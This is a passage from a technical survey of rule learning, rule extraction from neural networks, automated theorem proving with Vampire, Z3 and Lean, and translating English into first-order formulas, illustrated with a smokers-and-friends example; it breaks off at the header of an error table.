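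4. Train at least five networks from different random starting points and report each one separately. If they all predict the labels well but disagree about a predicate, the labels don't determine its meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.
5. Test the trained network on combinations missing from the training data and under a changed rule, as in the ambulance example.
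6. Repeat the check of the predicates whenever someone changes the rules or reuses the network for another task.

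## Learning formulas from data and reading them as explanations

The methods so far all need somebody to write the rules, and sometimes nobody can. A chemist may have measurements for hundreds of compounds but no formula that predicts which of them will work as a drug. The program then also has to find the formula. Whether that formula can be read as an explanation depends on how the program obtained it, though many people expect to read it that way because it is a formula and not a table of weights.

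### Finding a formula that fits

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the oldest approach. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines its input as background facts and positive and negative examples. The goal is to find a set of rules that, together with the facts, entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. ILP usually assumes a closed world.

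Suppose Alice and Carol smoke. Bob and Carol are friends of Alice, Alice is a friend of Dan, and Dan is a friend of Bob. Bob and Carol cough, but Alice and Dan do not. Popper, an ILP system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, searches in a loop:

1. It generates a short rule, such as Smokes(x) → Coughs(x).
2. It tests the rule on the examples. This one is right about Carol, misses Bob and wrongly includes Alice.
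3. It turns the errors into constraints. Because the rule misses Bob, no version with extra conditions can work on its own. Because it includes Alice, no set of rules that contains it can work either.
4. It generates a rule that the constraints still allow. Friends(x,y) → Coughs(x) includes all four people, which is too many, but it misses nobody, so a stricter version may fit.

Adding one condition to the last rule gives a formula that fits all four examples:

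∀x ∀y (Friends(x,y) ∧ Smokes(y) → Coughs(x))

Each new variable makes the search much larger. With two one-place and two two-place predicates, one variable gives 4 possible atoms, two variables give 12, three give 24 and four give 40. The number of ways to choose three different atoms for a rule's condition rises from 4 with one variable to 220 with two, 2,024 with three and 9,880 with four. If the language allows both quantifiers, the program also has to choose "for all" or "there exists" for every variable and put the quantifiers in the right order.

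*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) gives a larger example. With three one-place and five two-place predicates, and at most four literals and four variables per rule, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. Any set of these rules is a candidate hypothesis, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 candidates. The paper's program removes rules that cannot be useful for any set of examples, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even. In the best case, ten seconds of this preprocessing reduced Popper's learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

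Auxiliary predicates can shorten a set of learned rules but make it harder to find. If the facts mention only mothers and fathers, defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules, one for each three-step sequence of mothers and fathers. A system that invents a predicate Parent needs only three rules, two for Parent and one for the chain. But the data contain no examples of Parent, so the system can evaluate its definition only by how well the final rules work. *Turning 30* (2020) reports that early attempts at predicate invention failed and that the popular systems of the time did not support it. Newer systems do, often with templates that restrict the form of the rules.

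### Learning rules by gradient descent

Basic inductive logic programming (ILP) requires the rules to fit every example, so a single wrong label can exclude the correct formula. Newer systems can accept some errors in exchange for shorter rules. Another approach is to give the rules weights and train those weights like a neural network's.

Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette's ∂ILP (2018) lists every rule that a template allows and gives each one a weight. It applies all the rules with soft truth values for a fixed number of steps, then adjusts the weights to fit the labels. In a simplified version of the coughing example, the three rules above might start with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Only the second and third imply that Bob coughs, so Coughs(b) gets a value of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Only the first and second imply that Alice coughs, so Coughs(a) gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Raising the third rule's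 weight moves both values closer to their labels. The method tolerates some wrong labels, but it needs memory for every candidate rule and every ground atom, which limits it to small problems.

Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, instead work backward from a query. They represent each symbol as a vector and match two symbols to the degree that their vectors are similar, so a rule about "grandfather" can also apply to "grandpa". The number of possible proofs grows quickly with the number of facts.

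Instead of listing rules or proofs, Neural-LP (2017) and DRUM (2019) store each two-place predicate as a matrix with a 1 for every pair in the relation. Multiplying two of these matrices counts the two-step paths between each pair of objects. The model learns how much weight to give each predicate at each step, and a sequence of predicates with high weights becomes a rule. This works on much larger collections of facts, but the rules have to be chains. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023) adds that both systems train only on positive examples.

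The rules can also be wrong. *DRUM* (2019) reports experiments on family relations in which two of Neural-LP's three top-ranked rules for "son" were incorrect. One implied that a person's brother is also that person's son, because the way Neural-LP computes weights forces its second-best rule to share an atom with the best one. DRUM removes this restriction.

Later systems have replaced these four in turn. Delvecchio and colleagues describe NCRL (2023), which learns how short paths combine into longer ones, and DFORL (2024), which can find hidden predicates. NCRL does better on WN18RR, a standard test of predicting missing facts. *GLIDR* (2025) learns rules shaped like graphs instead of chains. Language models are another option for richer formulas with both quantifiers, because they can propose a whole formula without listing the alternatives.

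### Language models propose and an exact checker tests

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this approach. Each problem contains several "worlds", which are finite structures of 5 to 12 objects with two one-place and two two-place predicates, and every object is labeled "yes" or "no". The answer must be a single formula φ(x) that is true of exactly the objects labeled "yes" in every world. A program can check an answer exactly by evaluating the formula in each world.

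The best language model, Grok 4, found a fitting formula for 50.7 percent of the 375 problems that show all the facts. Models often replaced "for all" with "there exists", for example by writing "some neighbor has property P" when the right formula put a condition on all neighbors. In a version with missing facts, GPT-5.2 found a reasonably short formula for 93.2 percent of the problems that needed only "there exists", but for 25.3 percent of those that also needed "for all".

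In August 2026, Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, presented a system that uses the exact checker during the search and not only at the end:

1. The language model receives the worlds and labels and proposes a formula.
2. The checker evaluates the formula on every object and lists the misclassified ones, separating false positives from false negatives.
3. A repair program tries small edits. It can remove a condition, add "and r(x)" to exclude false positives, or add "or e(x)" to include objects that the formula missed. It keeps an edit only if fewer errors remain, or equally many with a simpler formula.
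4. If no errors remain, the program looks for a simpler formula that makes the same prediction for every object.
5. The best formula so far becomes the "frontier". The next prompt contains this formula and its remaining errors, and the loop continues for up to six calls to the model.

In one run, Grok 4.3 began with this formula (with Friends, Smokes and Coughs in place of the benchmark's letters):

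∃y (Friends(x,y) ∧ Smokes(y))

The formula produced 7 false positives and 10 false negatives. The repair program extended it by one step to "x has a friend who has a friend who smokes", which left only 3 false negatives. Given these errors, the model changed the ending to "who smokes or coughs", and the formula then fitted every label.

Batzoglou compared Hypothesis Frontier with repeated prompting, in which the same model received the original prompt up to six times and the program kept its best answer. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of them. On a set of 300 problems, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 51.0 percent with repeated prompting and 67.3 percent with Hypothesis Frontier. Hypothesis Frontier also needed fewer calls in every comparison.

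The comparison does not show which part of the system helped most, because repeated prompting included neither repair nor any information about errors. Depending on the model, repair alone reduced the errors in 83 to 98 percent of the wrong formulas it was tested on, but removed every error in only 1 to 8 percent.

### Fitting formulas that fail on new worlds

A formula can fit every label and still be wrong. It may be a long list of special cases, one for each accident of the worlds in the prompt. Batzoglou therefore tested the final formulas on up to five new worlds per problem, labeled with the formula that had generated the original labels. These are the results on 64 of the harder problems:

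| Model | Fits, repeated prompting | Fits, Hypothesis Frontier | Also correct on all new worlds, repeated prompting | Also correct on all new worlds, Hypothesis Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
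| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 20.3% |

Most of the gain from Hypothesis Frontier disappears on new worlds. The share of problems GPT-5.6 Terra fitted rose by 25 percentage points, but the share it both fitted and got right on the new worlds rose by only 4.7 points. Grok 4.5 did worse with Hypothesis Frontier than with repeated prompting.

Length was the best indicator of which formulas would hold. In the runs that Batzoglou analyzed, every formula that fit the data and was at most as long as the original was correct on all new worlds. Of those more than 25 symbols longer than the original, at most 1.7 percent were. Simplification occasionally corrects a wrong formula. It reduced one formula from 762 symbols to 16, and the short version was correct on all five new worlds, while the long one had failed on each. But when two formulas were both longer than the original, the shorter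 one was no more reliable. A user of such a system doesn't know the original's length and so must still test formulas on new data.

A symbolic solver can also do the whole search without a language model. Batzoglou tested two programs built on Z3, a widely used constraint solver, with 30 minutes per problem. The general version found formulas that fit the data for 41.3 percent of the 300 problems, but formulas that were also correct on all new worlds for only 14.0 percent. A specialized version that first tries a few short patterns reached 59.7 and 54.3 percent. Its 54.3 percent on new worlds is higher than the result of any language model with Hypothesis Frontier, the best of which reached 45.3 percent. On the 64 harder problems, the specialized version fit the data for only 28.1 percent and was correct on new worlds for 25.0 percent, behind both GPT-5.6 models.

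Both solvers check formulas exactly, so they differ because of where they search. The specialized solver's patterns include "every neighbor has some neighbor", the form of many of the benchmark's hidden formulas, and a new application might not provide such a strong hint. Running the specialized solver first and using Hypothesis Frontier only where that solver failed worked best. With two language models on the 300 problems, this combination fitted 77.8 percent and was correct on new worlds for 61.8 percent, with 46.6 percent fewer calls to the models.

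### When the formula is only a description

When a program uses the learned formula itself to classify objects, as with the formulas from Popper and Hypothesis Frontier, anyone who reads the formula correctly knows exactly what the program computes. A formula extracted from a neural network classifier can describe the network incorrectly.

Researchers assess such claims by soundness and completeness relative to the network. A set of rules is sound if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts everything the rules derive. It is complete if the rules derive everything the network predicts. Neither property guarantees that the rules are true of the world.

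Differentiable rule learners produce rules that look like the model but may only describe it. The reason is that they count paths, as Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, illustrate with a medical example. A DRUM model adds 1 to a patient's flu score for each contact who has flu and diagnoses flu if the score exceeds 1.5. The obvious rule to extract is "anyone in contact with a flu patient has flu". This rule is unsound, because it applies after one contact and the model needs two. Leaving the rule out makes the explanation incomplete, because nothing then accounts for the diagnoses after two contacts. The correct rule must mention two different contacts:

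Contact(x,y) ∧ Flu(y) ∧ Contact(x,z) ∧ Flu(z) ∧ y ≠ z → Flu(x)

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that extracts a sound and complete set of such rules from any DRUM model, but it can be too slow in practice. They also propose restricted models that make extraction easier. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) had already found that the right settings for Neural-LP guarantee soundness but not completeness. Simple shortcuts do not replace sound and complete extraction. *GLIDR* tried several ways of turning its soft weights into definite rules, and none worked best for every rule.

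### Rules that provably match a graph network

Provable extraction is possible for graph neural networks whose weights are never negative. Suppose a network gives each person a score of 0.6 for smoking plus 0.5 for every friend who smokes, and predicts AtRisk(x) if the total is at least 1. Extra facts can only raise the score. To check a rule, it is therefore enough to build the smallest dataset that satisfies its conditions and run the network on it:

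- A smoker with no friends scores 0.6, so "smokers are at risk" is unsound.
- A smoker with one smoking friend scores 1.1, so "smokers with a smoking friend are at risk" is sound.
- A non-smoker with two smoking friends scores 1.0, so "people with two smoking friends are at risk" is sound.

The two sound rules together cover every case in which the score reaches 1, so they are also complete. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that every network of this kind, with sum or maximum aggregation, has an equivalent set of Datalog rules with inequalities. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) characterizes the same kind of network by a modal logic without negation. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends rule extraction to networks that score possible links between objects.

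A single negative weight can rule out every sound Datalog rule for a predicate. If each friend who exercises lowers the score by 0.2, enough such friends will bring anyone below the threshold of 1. A Datalog rule still applies when new facts are added, so no Datalog rule that concludes AtRisk(x) is sound. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, found the same problem in a popular type of graph network. They proved that their trained networks had no sound Datalog rules, even when the training data came from simple Datalog rules, although many of the networks had high or nearly perfect accuracy. Setting small weights to zero during training produced more sound rules but reduced accuracy.

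In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied networks that average over neighbors. Some of these networks compute whether at least half of x's neighbors have property U. First-order logic cannot express this condition, so no first-order rules match those networks completely, but sound rules can still explain individual predictions. Forbidding negative weights lowered accuracy from 97.1 to 91.5 percent on data about universities but raised it from 75.2 to 93.4 percent on a collection of facts from the web.

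The extracted rules also revealed errors that the accuracy figures did not show. One network trained on the university data had learned that everything is a publication. This rule is sound, since the network makes that prediction for every object, but it is obviously false. Exact extraction can therefore expose faults in a network even when the rules are false about the world.

### Approximate explanations

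Most explanation methods only approximate the model. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the original model's behavior around a single case. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested whether such explanations also hold for other cases. On three credit datasets, LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8, 15.7 and 3.3 percent. A false positive is a person whom the explanation covers but for whom the model did not make the prediction being explained. Explanations made from the model's own rules had no false positives. The models tested were logical rules, so the errors came from the explanation method, not from any difficulty in putting the model into words.

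*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a list of rules that always gives the same output as the network, but such an exact list may be too long to use. A shorter list is easier to read but matches the network less often, although the first few rules usually account for most of the matches. A reader who relies on the shorter list needs to know how often it differs from the network, and in which cases.

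### Can people read the formulas?

A formula can be too long to read easily even when it is the model itself. The formulas that fitted the 64 harder problems with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 256 symbols before the final simplification and 197 after it. In Morris and Horrocks's university data, the rules that explained single predictions had 25 conditions on average. Looking for a simpler sound rule first reduced the average to 11, which is still a lot to keep in mind.

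Even a short formula can be unclear if nobody knows what its predicates mean. An ILP system that uses only the predicates in a database keeps the names people gave them, but invented predicates have no such names. NeSyFOLD, which Delvecchio and colleagues describe, learns rules about the internal features of an image network and afterward labels those features with words such as "bed" or "sky". The rule may be exact about the feature, while the label is only a best guess at what the feature detects. Learned predicates can also have the wrong meaning from the start, as with reasoning shortcuts.

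Few studies have tested formulas on human readers. Annotators in *DRUM* read ranked lists of rules without knowing which system had produced them and marked the first one that seemed wrong. They got further down DRUM's lists than Neural-LP's. This shows that the rules looked plausible, but not that they helped anyone understand or predict anything.

Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988, which requires a learned formula to measurably improve the performance of people who receive it. Cropper and Dumančić cite two studies that applied this test to ILP. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues (2018) found that people classified new examples better after seeing the learned rules. Lun Ai and colleagues (2021) used simple two-player games and found that learned rules helped people only if the rules were not too complex and saved enough mental work. Rules that did not meet these conditions made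 people play worse than people who had learned without help.

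## Proving conclusions from formulas

Automated theorem provers can show that a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, whether the formulas were written by hand or learned from data. They add the negation of the conclusion to these premises and try to derive a contradiction, without examining any structures. If they succeed, no structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the premises entail the conclusion. Testing a formula in a few finite worlds can't establish entailment.

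### Refuting "Bob does not smoke"

Suppose the premises are Smokes(a), Friends(a,b) and the smokers rule, and the conclusion is Smokes(b). The prover negates the conclusion and rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is an "or" of literals, which are atoms or negated atoms, and each of its variables stands for any object. "If A then B" becomes "not A or B", so the four clauses are:

1. ¬Smokes(x) ∨ ¬Friends(x,y) ∨ Smokes(y)
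2. Smokes(a)
3. Friends(a,b)
4. ¬Smokes(b)

The prover then applies resolution, a rule that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. It looks for an atom in one clause and a negated atom in another that become identical under some substitution for the variables. Finding this substitution is called unification. The new clause consists of all the other literals of both clauses, after the substitution:

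5. ¬Smokes(x) ∨ ¬Friends(x,b), from clauses 1 and 4 with y = b
6. ¬Smokes(a), from clauses 5 and 3 with x = a
7. The empty clause, from clauses 6 and 2

An "or" with no parts is false in every structure. A derived clause is true in every structure where the clauses it came from are true, so clauses 1 to 4 cannot all be true in the same structure, and Smokes(b) follows.

Clause 5 means that no smoker is a friend of Bob. It covers every x at once, while grounding would need a separate copy for each person. To keep clauses this general, the prover always uses the least specific substitution that works. Setting x to Carol in clause 5 would also have been correct, but the resulting clause would have been useless here.

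Resolution needs a second rule, factoring, which merges literals in the same clause that unify. Smokes(x) ∨ Smokes(y) and ¬Smokes(x) ∨ ¬Smokes(y) contradict each other, but resolving them only produces clauses with two literals. Factoring reduces the first to Smokes(x) and the second to ¬Smokes(x), and resolving these gives the contradiction.

### Skolem terms for "there exists"

Clauses have no way to express "there exists", so the prover has to remove existential quantifiers first. Skolemization, named after the logician Thoralf Skolem, turns ∀x ∃y Friends(x,y) into a clause by replacing y with a term f(x), where f is a new function symbol that picks a suitable person for each x:

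Friends(x,f(x))

For ∃y ∀x Friends(x,y), a new constant s is enough to replace y, giving the clause Friends(x,s). The constant must be new because reusing b, the constant for Bob, would turn the premise into "everyone is a friend of Bob", which the original does not imply. A Skolemized formula is not equivalent to the original, but one is satisfiable exactly when the other is, which is sufficient for proof by refutation.

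We can prove that Alice is a friend of some smoker if we replace the premise Friends(a,b) with Friends(x,f(x)). The negated conclusion is ¬Friends(a,z) ∨ ¬Smokes(z). Resolving it with the new premise gives ¬Smokes(f(a)). Resolving that with the smokers rule gives ¬Smokes(x) ∨ ¬Friends(x,f(a)), and using the new premise again gives ¬Smokes(a), which contradicts Smokes(a). The smoker is f(a), a person not named in any premise.

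Converting a formula to clauses can make it much longer. For example, (A₁ and B₁) or (A₂ and B₂) or … or (A₁₀ and B₁₀) expands into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses. Provers avoid this by introducing new predicates as names for parts of the formula.

### Equality and saturation

Modern provers such as Vampire and E handle equality with superposition, which unifies one side of an equation with part of another clause and replaces that part with the equation's other side. Ordinary clauses stating that equal things have the same properties could also handle equality, but they produce far too many conclusions.

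Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small theorem about groups: if x·x is the identity e for every x, then x·y = y·x. The other premises are x·(y·z) = (x·y)·z and e·x = x. The negated conclusion means that some pair breaks the claim, so Skolemization names the pair: s·t ≠ t·s. Vampire's proof amounts to this:

1. x·(x·y) = y, because x·(x·y) = (x·x)·y = e·y.
2. y·(x·y) = x. Since (x·y)·(x·y) = e, we have x·(y·(x·y)) = e, and multiplying by x on the left gives the result.
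3. Replacing x with y and y with x·y in line 1 gives y·(y·(x·y)) = x·y. By line 2, the part in the outer brackets is x, so y·x = x·y.
4. This contradicts s·t ≠ t·s.

The printed proof has 15 lines, but their numbers run up to 250, because most of the formulas that Vampire produced along the way were of no use. Choosing what to work on next is the main difficulty. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, describes the usual search, called saturation:

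1. Put all clauses in a "passive" set and start with an empty "active" set.
2. Move one clause from the passive set to the active set.
3. Derive everything that follows in one step from this clause and the active clauses, and add the results to the passive set.
4. Repeat until the empty clause appears, the passive set runs out or the time limit expires.

By default, Vampire alternates between selecting the oldest clause and the one with the fewest symbols. It also deletes redundant clauses and restricts which literals and which sides of equations it may use. For example, resolving the smokers rule with itself gives a rule about friends of friends, then one about friends of friends of friends, and so on without end. If the prover may use the rule only through its Friends condition, it needs a fact that two people are friends before it can apply the rule, so these chains never arise. In principle,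 the prover can still prove every theorem it could prove without the restrictions. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, tested the ordering restrictions on problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for provers. Vampire's default settings solved 55.3 percent of the problems, compared with 40.4 percent without the restrictions.

### Adding instances of quantified rules

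SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 have a core that decides whether ground (variable-free) formulas about equality, arithmetic and similar subjects can all be true together. The solver stores quantified rules separately and adds ground instances of them as needed. Herbrand's theorem guarantees that any contradictory set of clauses has a finite set of ground instances that is already contradictory, so the problem is to find those instances.

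One method adds an instance of a rule when a known fact matches the rule's pattern. If the pattern for the smokers rule is Friends(x,y), the fact Friends(a,b) matches it, and the solver adds Smokes(a) ∧ Friends(a,b) → Smokes(b). Together with Friends(a,b), Smokes(a) and ¬Smokes(b), this instance produces a contradiction. But the method can miss an instance that a proof needs, and it can run forever. For example, with the rule Friends(x,y) → Friends(y,f(y)) and the same pattern, Friends(a,b) yields Friends(b,f(b)), which matches the pattern and yields Friends(f(b),f(f(b))), and so on.

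Z3 can also build a candidate structure from the ground facts and test the quantified rules in it. If a rule fails for some objects, Z3 adds the rule's instance for those objects and builds a new candidate. If every rule holds, the candidate is a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Fully automatic provers can collect instances too. *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* (Fixman, Rømming and Holden, 2026) presents SATResetCoP, which builds small partial proofs and sends ground instances of their clauses to a propositional solver. At a dead end, it discards the partial proof but keeps the instances. It solved 3,587 of 18,672 problems, compared with 3,058 for an older version that backtracks. The older version solved 180 problems that SATResetCoP did not, so the two explore different parts of the search space.

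### Proved, refuted or unknown

A prover can stop for three reasons, and only two of them answer the user's question:

| Result | What the prover found | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A contradiction from the premises and the negated conclusion | The conclusion follows |
| Countermodel | A structure with true premises and a false conclusion | The conclusion does not follow |
| Timeout or "unknown" | Neither | Nothing about the conclusion |

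Suppose the premises are only the smokers rule and Friends(a,b). With the restriction to the Friends condition, the prover derives ¬Smokes(a) ∨ Smokes(b), then ¬Smokes(a), and then has no inferences left to make. Since its rules are complete, running out of inferences without finding a contradiction shows that a countermodel exists, for example one in which nobody smokes. This reasoning fails if the prover has discarded clauses to save time, as it does under many fast settings, and it must then report "unknown".

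Reporting a timeout as "does not follow" would produce many errors. Chvalovský and colleagues tested Vampire on 5,000 problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a collection of formal mathematics in which every theorem has a human-written proof. Vampire proved 1,543 of them with its default settings and about 12 seconds per problem. Reporting the other 3,457 timeouts as "does not follow" would have been wrong, since people had already proved those theorems. No time limit removes this risk in general, because first-order entailment is only semi-decidable.

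To establish the open-world answer Unknown, a system needs two structures that satisfy the premises, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. A timeout doesn't show that both structures exist.

Competitions show how often each result occurs. According to TPTP, Vampire 5.0 proved 455 of 500 first-order theorems in the 2025 world championship for provers, ahead of iProver with 367 and E with 364. In a division for conclusions that do not follow, it found countermodels for 110 of 150 problems. These rates don't apply to an average problem, because the organizers leave out problems that most provers or none can solve. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire won every division again in July 2026. Timeouts were much more common in the 2025 contest for SMT solvers. SMT-COMP's *UF (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists 2,857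 problems with quantifiers and a limit of 20 minutes each. The winner, cvc5, refuted 764, found 394 satisfiable and ran out of time on the remaining 1,699.

### Letting a network guide the search

Every clause a prover derives follows from the clauses it started with, whatever order it works in. If a neural network chooses the next clause, a bad choice therefore wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

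In Suda's system, a graph neural network reads the clauses once, before the search, and computes a vector for each symbol and clause. Smaller networks then score each new clause from its symbols and its derivation. The scores don't depend on names, so replacing Smokes with P everywhere would not change them. For training, Suda records successful runs and raises the scores of clauses that ended up in the proof relative to the other waiting clauses. With a limit of about 10 seconds per problem, the guided prover solved 20 percent more problems not seen in training than the unguided version. Scoring took about a third of its computation, but on problems that both versions solved, the guided prover processed 5.5 times fewer clauses on average. With a longer limit, it also solved 49 problems for which TPTP had no recorded solution.

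Chvalovský and colleagues extended the experiment to problems from three proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs:

| Problems | Number | Default Vampire | With learned clause choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (same problems as in training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 |
| Mizar (new problems) | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle (new problems) | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 |
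| Coq (new problems) | 5,000 | 399 | 772 |

The gains did not transfer to other collections. A network trained on one collection made Vampire perform worse on the others than it did with its default settings. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped on Mizar problems until the researchers removed TPTP's own Mizar problems from the training data. The networks had probably learned how each collection encodes its problems rather than how to prove theorems in general. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days nearly matched the four specialized ones.

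Provers also solve more problems when they try several strategies, or combinations of settings. Vampire has more than 80 main options, and an automatic search found five strategies that together solved 10,719 TPTP problems, compared with 8,574 for the default alone. Adding learned guidance for choosing clauses to all five raised the total to 12,207. This guidance helps less when there are hundreds of strategies, because together they eventually solve most of the problems that guidance would have solved. After 20 days of searching for strategies, guidance added 4.1 percent to the number of problems covered. It helped more under a time limit of about 12 seconds, raising coverage from 67.8 to 76.1 percent. A learned selector can also predict which strategy to try first on a given problem.

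The third use is premise selection. A library may contain tens of thousands of theorems, but a proof needs perhaps ten of them. A selector, either a learned model or a simple heuristic based on shared symbols, passes only the most promising theorems to the prover. Chvalovský and colleagues cite an evaluation of ENIGMA, an earlier learned guidance system, and related methods on Mizar. The provers solved about 75 percent of the problems when given only the premises of the human proof, but about 60 percent when given everything proved earlier.

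Neither kind of guidance can produce a false proof, but both affect negative answers. If a selector drops Smokes(a) from the smokers example, the prover finds the countermodel described above, although Smokes(b) follows from the full set. To show that a conclusion does not follow, a countermodel must also satisfy the premises the selector dropped. Learned clause choice can also make a prover incomplete if new clauses keep scoring higher than one the proof needs. The prover can prevent this by periodically choosing the oldest clause.

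### What a user gets from a proof

A proof lists the premises behind its conclusion. Even if a network supplies 1,000 facts about a group of people, the proof that Bob smokes depends only on the rule and two of those facts, Smokes(a) and Friends(a,b), so these are the two network outputs worth checking. If each has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the rule is true, the conclusion has at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

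The list can also reveal contradictory premises. If a proof that Carol smokes never uses the negated conclusion ¬Smokes(c), the premises themselves are contradictory.

A second program can check the proof without repeating the search. Vampire has around 200 inference rules, and a user who accepts its answers trusts the code for all of them. Bodingbauer and colleagues made Vampire write its proofs as files for Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step. Lean accepted 3,785 of 3,860 proofs of problems already in clause form and 3,296 of 3,897 proofs of general first-order problems. Most failures were timeouts on large files, and others came from steps the translation didn't yet support. The rate was lower for general problems because the conversion to clauses, including Skolemization, is difficult to rebuild.

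A checker can't verify Skolemization like an ordinary step because the resulting formula does not follow from the original. ProoVer's *Proof Structure*, the format for a new competition between proof checkers, requires checkers to verify Skolemization and the negation of the conclusion themselves, but lets them pass other steps to an outside prover. The main competition, described by Sutcliffe (2026) in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, ranks systems by the number of problems they solve with an acceptable proof or model.

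### Lean and the machine-checked proofs of 2026

Lean uses a richer logic, dependent type theory, in which formulas can quantify over sets, functions and properties as well as objects. It can therefore define reachability, which first-order logic cannot. Carol is reachable from Alice if she belongs to every set that contains everyone Alice is a friend of and everyone any member of the set is a friend of. But if "every set" covers all possible sets of people, no proof system can derive everything that follows, so Gödel's completeness theorem has no counterpart here.

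Most of the large machine-checked proofs of 2026 are in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August and that all ten came with Lean certificates.

Language models write the proofs, working in a loop with the checker. In *h1*, a system by Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), the model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and tries again until a separate validator accepts the proof of the original statement. The validator rejects placeholders and added assumptions. With GPT-5.5, the system proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight open problems, and some of its successful attempts followed hundreds of failed rounds.

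These results are strong evidence for exact checking. A model that is often wrong can still deliver reliable proofs, because only proofs that pass the check are accepted. Checking a proof also takes much less time than finding one. In *Eureka* (2026), a public proof service that also solved 670 PutnamBench problems, generating text took 86 percent of the running time and checking proofs in Lean took 9 percent.

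Lean proofs found by language models are much weaker evidence for first-order logic. They rely on Lean's richer logic and large library, and a language model did the searching instead of resolution or saturation. Nobody compared these systems with a version restricted to first-order formulas. Some research questions can be stated in first-order logic, such as the implications Janota (2025) used to test Vampire in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*.

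Proof assistants also use first-order provers, through tools called hammers. Sledgehammer for Isabelle and CoqHammer for Coq select premises from the library, translate them and the goal into first-order logic, and run provers on the result. If a prover succeeds, the hammer uses the premises from that proof to rebuild the argument in the assistant's logic, so a mistake in the translation can't introduce a false theorem. In the 2025 competition, Vampire 5.0 solved 434 of 1,000 Sledgehammer problems and E solved 429.

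The translation has to express types, which ordinary first-order logic lacks. One way is to add a predicate as a guard, so that a statement about all people becomes ∀x (Person(x) → ...). Another is to attach a type label to each term. Going from Vampire to Lean raises a different problem, because first-order domains always contain at least one object but a type in Lean can be empty. Bodingbauer and colleagues therefore have to state explicitly that the domain is not empty. They hope eventually to turn Vampire into a hammer for Lean.

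The kernel does not check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. When Moalla and colleagues ran their system on a public collection of open conjectures, it found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The disproof was correct for the Lean version of the conjecture, which was missing a hypothesis.

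## Translating text into formulas and checking the translation

Translating ordinary English into formulas is riskier than stating a mathematical conjecture in Lean, because English leaves more implicit and has no predefined vocabulary. When a language model translates a text and a solver answers questions about it, the solver's answers are reliable only if the model's formulas capture what the text means.

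### From a paragraph to an answer

Take the text "Alice smokes. She is a friend of Bob's. Anyone who has a friend who smokes also smokes" and the question "Does Bob smoke?" The usual pipeline, which systems such as Logic-LM and LINC followed in 2023, has four steps:

1. The language model fixes a vocabulary: constants a and b, Smokes(x) for "x smokes" and Friends(x,y) for "x is a friend of y".
2. It translates each premise, here into Smokes(a), Friends(a,b) and the smokers rule.
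3. It translates the question into Smokes(b).
4. A solver tests whether the premises entail Smokes(b), and separately whether they entail ¬Smokes(b). The answer is True if only the first holds, False if only the second holds and Unknown if neither does. If both hold, the premises contradict each other.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing the vocabulary as a separate task, because a program can compare two formulas only if they share a signature. Translation can also require context. If "she" refers to someone named in the previous sentence, a model that sees only the current sentence can't know who she is. *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) translates one sentence at a time and lists such links between sentences as a limitation.

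### Eight kinds of error

Most of these types come from a taxonomy by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, with the examples changed to smokers:

| Error | Text | Wrong translation | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
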